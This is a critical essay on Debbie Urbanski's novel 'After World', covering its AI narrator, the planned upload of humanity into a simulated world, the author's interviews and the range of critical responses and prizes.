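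A believer in the archive could answer that this doesn't matter much, as long as somebody with Sen's memories and character lives happily. Dana seems to have believed something stronger. In an exchange quoted on Goodreads, she promises Sen that they will see each other again and that "it never ends". Sen asks what never ends, and Dana says, "Our souls. Our data." But even the weaker answer requires the archive to reproduce Sen's character accurately, and the plan is to improve that character.

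### A world nobody can ruin

A faded poster on the front door of Sen's family home advertises Afterworld with the line "Happiness doesn't have only one address!" The home's windows are boarded up because neighbourhood boys threw rocks through them. The longer version of the promise, which Sawyer quotes, offers each person "An optimized version unable to damage ecosystems, consume finite resources, or enact harm". If that second chance doesn't work out, people are promised a third, a fourth if necessary, and so on.

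For Doctorow, Maia is appealing because people could live there without knowing that everything they do makes the planet worse. That would be a relief for Sen. As a child she spent her weekends kneeling to caged animals, and when she protested that she wasn't destroying anything, Lindsy chuckled and said, "Oh, now, wouldn't that be nice."

But the promise contradicts itself. If nobody in Maia can do harm, it is hard to see how a chance could fail. Urbanski told McConnell that she doesn't expect humans to be perfect in their new form either, which is why Maia will probably need rebooting. In that case the residents can still ruin things, and Maia is a world like ours except that it can be reset. Presumably someone other than the residents resets it, and the promise doesn't cover what happens to the people living in the version that gets wiped. Urbanski also suggested that we already treat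 the Earth as if we could start over once the climate gets bad enough, though we can't.

If the promise is literally true and the residents cannot hurt each other, they lose something else. They never have to hold their temper or decide to forgive, and trusting them means little because they could do nothing wrong. Sen's mothers often hurt her, and what love they show her lies partly in trying not to, as when Dana, not knowing what to do, sits in the dark and slows her own breathing. An optimised Dana would never have been sharp with her daughter, and Sen might not recognise her.

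### Urbanski's own view

In *The Big Idea*, Urbanski hedges her description of the plan. Only bodies disappear, "in theory", and people will be happy, "according to the AI in charge at least". She follows this with "Win-win", then says that she does not want humans to disappear but thought imagining it would be a useful thought experiment.

Urbanski finds some consolation in the idea of humanity's end. She told McConnell that it comforts her to think how small humans are in geological time, with all our history one day compressed into a layer as thin as a sheet of paper. She told Knych that the world is "probably better off without us in a lot of ways", and she told Willis that the world being OK in her novel is "a bit of hope". But when McConnell mentioned a survey in which 40 per cent of about 200 people expected climate change to destroy civilisation as we know it, Urbanski said this made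 her sad. She pointed out that losing a civilisation is not the same as going extinct, and said she still hopes "we're going to be able to figure stuff out".

A person can be glad that the forest will outlive them without wanting to die sooner. Urbanski's hope for readers is fairly modest. She told Book Notions she would be happy if they wondered whether we overvalue humans and undervalue other species when we try to solve the climate crisis. She refused to end the book with survivors in space out of the same concern. She told McConnell that people who leave before they have learned to value anything outside themselves are "just running away from our problems". She doesn't oppose space travel itself, and told Knych that it is almost a form of art.

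The novel is harsher than its author about who gets to judge whether humanity's end is a loss or a gain. While Sen is panicking under the highway, the narrator describes moths mating around her and observes that there will be more moths and no more humans. Whether the world has lost or gained by this "depends on who or what is asking the questions". Since moths don't ask questions, only the machines will be left to ask them once Sen is dead.

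### The argument with *Station Eleven*

Sen reads *Station Eleven* alone in the cabin. In Emily St. John Mandel's 2014 novel, a flu kills most of humanity, and a company of actors and musicians travels between the settlements that remain. Urbanski told McConnell that when Mandel's characters see the world awakening, they see electric light and a town with a newspaper. In Sen's situation, "awakening" means cities turning into forest, with the humans gone.

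Urbanski enjoyed *Station Eleven* as a page-turner but told Knych that it is "very human-centered and pro-humanity". She isn't sure that rebuilding the lost society is a good idea, or that it would happen the way it does in that novel. Her doubt about whether it would happen is the weaker one. Early readers of *After World* asked why nobody in it forms a community, and Urbanski felt that the answer was clear from the pandemic, when in her experience it was everyone for themselves. She concedes that other people's experience was different, and hers is weak evidence for how twelve billion people would behave. Her doubt about whether rebuilding is a good idea is stronger, though a little unfair to Mandel. A flu ended the old society in *Station Eleven*, so Mandel's characters can want that society back without wanting the cause of the disaster back, whereas in *After World* the old society was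 the cause.

The scholarly study *Ecocollapse Fiction and Cultures of Human Extinction* argues that climate fiction has tended to avoid the possibility of human extinction and favour happy endings. Bren Ram, in the Ancillary Review of Books, calls *After World* a counterpoint to stories that assume, without question, that their characters should survive. Urbanski's favourite post-apocalyptic novel is Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, because it captures how devastating an apocalypse would be to live through, although she finds even its ending "strangely hopeful".

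She also objects to the genre's mothers, who tend to be superheroes, as in *Divergent*, or helpless, as in *The Hunger Games*. Dana is neither. On the walk to the cabin, she allows Sen eight peanuts and calls it rationing. Sen says she would call it starving. Dana replies, "Oh honey, this isn't starving," presumably because she is thinking of what comes later.

Still, the novel never entirely drops the idea that a human should be watching. Its glossary defines "Anthropocentric Dependency" as the opinion that the planet will blink out when the last human dies, and adds, "We are not that important." Yet the Department of Transition posts witnesses all over the world so that someone will see the planet change. Sen is an ungrateful witness, writing in her last notebook, "I am sick of the trees today." In a letter she leaves on her mattress, addressed to "whatever you are", she hopes that birds,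 wildflowers and deep rivers will cover what was once her world, "like they said it would". She also hopes this richness will frighten whoever reads the letter, because she wants them to see the world as it really is, a place that "would prefer to find you dead".

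## How did critics and readers receive the book?

Most critics admired *After World*, but most of those who did also warned that it might not suit every reader. Kirkus Reviews calls it "certainly not for everyone", and Sawyer, in Strange Horizons, doubts that it will suit every taste. A reader on Hardcover says that people looking for a fun post-apocalyptic romp will be disappointed. The author M. Darusha Wehm picks it as a favourite of the year in BookDNA's *The best books of 2024*, calling it "often dizzyingly confusing" and urging anyone who likes the sound of that to get it right away. The novel averages 3.6 on Hardcover, but from only eight ratings.

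### Lists, charts and a torte

The most sceptical professional review came from Publishers Weekly, three months before publication. The reviewer finds Urbanski's experiments with point of view "technically fascinating" and often poetic, but says the mystery of who is compiling Sen's story "is not a page-turner". To see how "computer and girl shape one another", a reader must get through the torte recipe, the four pages of deleted directories and a chart of Sen's screams per 100 days. The reviewer says that whether this is worth it depends on whether the reader wants straightforward science fiction or a "challenging technological tone poem".

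Mercik, reviewing for the British Fantasy Society, agrees that the lists can be tedious, including the glossary's list of words due for removal, and finds the machine's language clunky. But Mercik thinks all of this "has its weight" and calls even the clunkiness "a declaration of sorts", without explaining what it declares. The glossary is probably the best example in support of Mercik's view, because it turns into its compiler's diary after the reader has started skimming the entries and stopped expecting to find a person in them.

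Sawyer goes further and argues that the difficulty "forces the reader to slow down and think", as it does in *House of Leaves*. He also says the storyworker's growing empathy for Sen makes the book "a genuine novel rather than an experiment with form". The Publishers Weekly reviewer also sees the relationship as the payoff, but complains that it takes a long time to arrive. The two critics mostly agree about what is good in the book but disagree about how long a reader should have to wait for it.

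Others enjoyed the machine voice for its own sake. Library Journal says Urbanski "expertly mimics generative-AI text" and sets it against emotional prose. Sawyer thinks the novel resembles what AIs now produce when they try to be creative. The resemblance is fairly loose, since the storyworker sounds more like an inventory than like the overwrought nature writing Urbanski got from GPT-4.

### Urbanski's defence of difficulty

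Urbanski has defended the novel's difficulty in interviews. She told Knych that she likes both her reading and her writing "to feel difficult", especially where the emotions ought to be difficult. If the novel's events were really happening, she would want people to picture them and feel uncomfortable, and she thinks discomfort is "an okay emotion for a reader".

One of Urbanski's models is *Riddley Walker*, Russell Hoban's 1980 novel, set long after a nuclear war and written in a broken-down English. She made no progress reading it alone, then read it with a friend, one chapter a week, reading aloud and stopping to ask what was happening. She called it "not exactly fun to read" but an amazing experience. She made concessions in her own novel. Her editor wanted signposts for the reader, such as helpful chapter titles and shorter paragraphs, and he talked her out of some of the most gruesome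 material.

This is a good answer to people who found the book upsetting, but a weaker one to people who found it dull, because boredom is not the discomfort Urbanski has in mind. She conceded part of the point when she cut the hieroglyphics and Pig Latin. Readers can find a reason for nearly everything she kept. The torte recipe makes a cruel contrast with the girl's diet of two foul-tasting portions of protein. If the deleted directories are the files that the storyworker erases, their length shows how much evidence is gone. But readers can see the point of a list from its first few lines and still have four pages left to read.

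Sawyer says he was not sure he would enjoy the novel when he started it, but he ended up predicting that it would be one of his books of the year. His experience counts against another defence of the novel, which Publishers Weekly comes close to making, that unhappy readers simply picked up the wrong book. That defence is partly right, but a reader's initial tastes don't determine whether they will like the novel, and a reader who started with doubts and kept them may have a fair complaint.

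### Could it happen?

The Publishers Weekly reviewer also says that the setting, judged as genre science fiction, "fails the most basic test of initial plausibility" and so never takes hold of the imagination. The reviewer doesn't say which part of the setting is implausible.

Other critics found the setting convincing. Coates credits the novel with "believable global peril". Lawrence Bonk, in Engadget's *Our favorite books we read in 2024* (2024), finds the invented news articles and essays about humanity's last decades "all-too-plausible". Doctorow writes that he may never have felt such sustained and deepening dread from a book, which suggests that the setting affected him.

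They may be talking about different things. The collapse, with its shortages, bans and useless household measures, is easy to believe in, but the plan is much harder to believe in because it requires a virus that reaches everyone on Earth, an archive that records twelve billion people in a few years, and drones that keep delivering food when almost nobody is left to feed. If the noble sacrifice is only a story people tell themselves, as Doctorow thinks, the slogans don't need to convince the reader. This reading explains why people go along with the plan, but not who keeps the drones flying.

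How much the plan's logistics bother critics doesn't seem to depend on how much science fiction they have read. Sawyer spent 25 years as librarian of the Science Fiction Foundation's collection in Liverpool, and the premise didn't bother him. He calls *After World* a science fiction novel that "doesn't put much store in science fiction". Urban Waite makes a similar distinction in a San Francisco Chronicle review, excerpted on the review-collecting site Book Marks. Waite compares Urbanski to Annalee Newitz and William Gibson but says only that she has written "what might be described as science fiction". The logistics matter less to readers who, like Urbanski, take the plan as a thought experiment.

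### A plea for human life?

Critics disagree more deeply about the novel's argument. Kirkus Reviews thinks it "ultimately makes a plea for the unique value of every human life", because the narrator gets worse at keeping Sen's humanity in perspective the more it knows about her. The judges at ASLE (2025), who gave the novel their creative writing award, also call it "a plea for the unique value of human life", as well as a love letter to the natural world and a requiem for human civilisation. Coates, however, thinks that the book leaves its questions unanswered and that its sadness "never gives over to issuing judgment".

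Kirkus is right that the storyworker pleads for Sen, but the storyworker learned about people from novels, and it pleads for the one person it was assigned to study. Kirkus itself extends the plea to every person. That is reasonable, since everybody else in the archive had a life that somebody could have studied as closely. Still, the novel leaves room for a reader to believe that each human life is precious and doubt that there must always be more humans.

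The Kirkus reading sounds opposed to Bren Ram's view of the novel as a counterpoint to survival stories, but the two are compatible. Ram's review appeared in the Ancillary Review of Books, and Book Marks excerpts it and classifies it as a rave. Ram calls the novel slow, lonely and bleak, and wishes everyone had read it before this decade began. Ram also looks forward to returning to page one and making Sen live again. The storyworker wants the same thing, although Sen's body appears at the beginning of the book.

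Helen McColpin's review in The Massachusetts Review best supports Ram's point. Most post-apocalyptic fiction shows a ruined landscape, but Urbanski leaves the landscape intact, in descriptions McColpin finds "lush and stunning", and shows the damage in the bodies of the surviving humans. McColpin also doubts that the novel expresses much faith in self-sacrifice, since even Sen's mothers, progressive nature lovers who have done their best for the climate, cannot welcome their own extinction. She admires Urbanski for giving the mothers their own tragedies, while other novels treat a mother as an extension of her child.

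McColpin, though, thinks the book is mainly about writing. She calls it a process novel, meaning that its subject is the storyworker's attempt to write a novel, and she sees the instructions telling witnesses to pay attention and write for no reader as its centre. This reading accounts for more of the book than the others do, because the citations, the log lines and the quarrels with Emly are all about how to write down a life. But McColpin takes the instructions too much at face value when she calls them profound. They come from the people who ration Sen's food by the quality of her notes, so somebody, or something, must be reading those notes.

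McColpin gave ChatGPT three pages of jumbled notes on the novel and asked it for a review. She found the result "surprisingly good", which made her worry about becoming obsolete. She still wrote her own review and opened it with this story, reasoning that ChatGPT would have gone straight to the point.

### The likeable machine

Doctorow suggests that the storyworker might be more relatable than Sen. Her mothers rarely let their love show, he points out, while the storyworker becomes steadily more sympathetic to Sen and to vanished humanity in general. He calls it "a very convincing alien" and thinks it takes an alien to see what is both flawed and glorious about people. He recommends the book to anyone who enjoyed the animal minds in Laura Jean McKay's *The Animals in That Country*. (His review calls the simulated world Gaia. The novel's name for it is Maia, and Gaia, the Greek name for the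 Earth, would suit the place people are leaving.)

"Alien" and "relatable" are somewhat at odds. The storyworker learned its manners from novels, so it is not surprising that novel readers warm to it. It also has an unfair advantage over Sen, because it chooses what readers see of her and she never describes it. Emily Whitmore comes close to this point in a starred Booklist review, quoted by Simon & Schuster, when she calls it "a genius element" that Sen turns out to be "the vehicle of the storytelling" and not the narrator.

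Reviewers and the publisher refer to the narrator in different ways. Sawyer uses "her", the publisher uses "they", and Mercik uses "it", "his" and "themselves" within a few lines. Doctorow mostly uses the narrator's full serial number.

### Funny, bleak or hopeful

Sawyer finds more humor in the novel than other critics do. He calls it "sardonically comic" as well as alarming and depressing, and quotes Wynn Zable, the former author of apocalypse novels, remembering that "People used to read those books for fun." He admits that the joke works best on people who, like him, have read far too many such novels.

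The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Urbanski, Debbie* describes a darkness that "at points seems immeasurable" and doesn't mention jokes. It cites the influence of Michel Faber or Cormac McCarthy, particularly where those writers put stock situations of the genre "under icy surveillance". McCarthy is a likely influence, since *The Road* is Urbanski's favourite post-apocalyptic novel, and "surveillance" suits a narrator that works from camera feeds. At Engadget, Bonk finds "little bits of levity" but calls the novel the most emotionally devastating book he read in 2024.

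The humour Sawyer finds and the dread Doctorow describes are largely compatible. Sawyer's examples, such as the exit ships that go nowhere, come from the background of the story, and none involves Sen. The dread sharpens whenever Sen is frightened and her mothers are unkind about it.

Several critics also find hope in the novel, though for different reasons than Urbanski. Mercik finds it in the storyworker's stubborn attempts to save Sen, which suggest that the human spirit persists even after an official decision to end it. Urbanski is glad that the nonhuman world survives. When one of Knych's fellow readers called the ending both sad and hopeful, Urbanski said she liked "hopeful".

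### Prizes and lists

The ASLE award is the novel's most significant honour, because it comes from an association of people who study environmental writing. ASLE gives its book awards every two years and announced this one in July 2025 at its conference at the University of Maryland. The judges thought the experimental form served the novel's themes "perfectly", so they side with Sawyer in the argument about the lists. *After World* also won the fiction prize at the regional CNY Book Awards (YMCA of Central New York, *2025 CNY Book Awards Winners*, 2025). Thaddeus Rutkowski, a writer from outside the region, chose it from three finalists.

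Simon & Schuster advertises *After World* as a "Best Book of the Year" at five outlets, but at least one of these listings is less impressive than it sounds. The publisher includes the novel among the Los Angeles Times' "Best Tech Books of 2023", but it is not one of the ten books in Brian Merchant's column for the newspaper, *The 10 best tech books of 2023* (2023). Merchant recommends it after the ten, with three other novels in a "speculative fiction bonus round", and says that these may not count as tech books.

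Bonk chose *After World* for Engadget's list of its staff's personal favourites. The Strange Horizons honour was also an individual choice, made by Sawyer as he had promised in his review. He calls the book the most imaginative and thought-provoking new novel he read in 2024, and concedes that his description of it may not help "people wanting a fun read". Booklist named it one of the year's ten best debuts in science fiction, fantasy and horror, and the San Francisco Chronicle included it among its favourite books of 2023.

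The publisher also quotes reviews selectively. Kirkus ends by calling the novel "A difficult but deeply moving story of grief and love", but Simon & Schuster's page omits the words "A difficult but".
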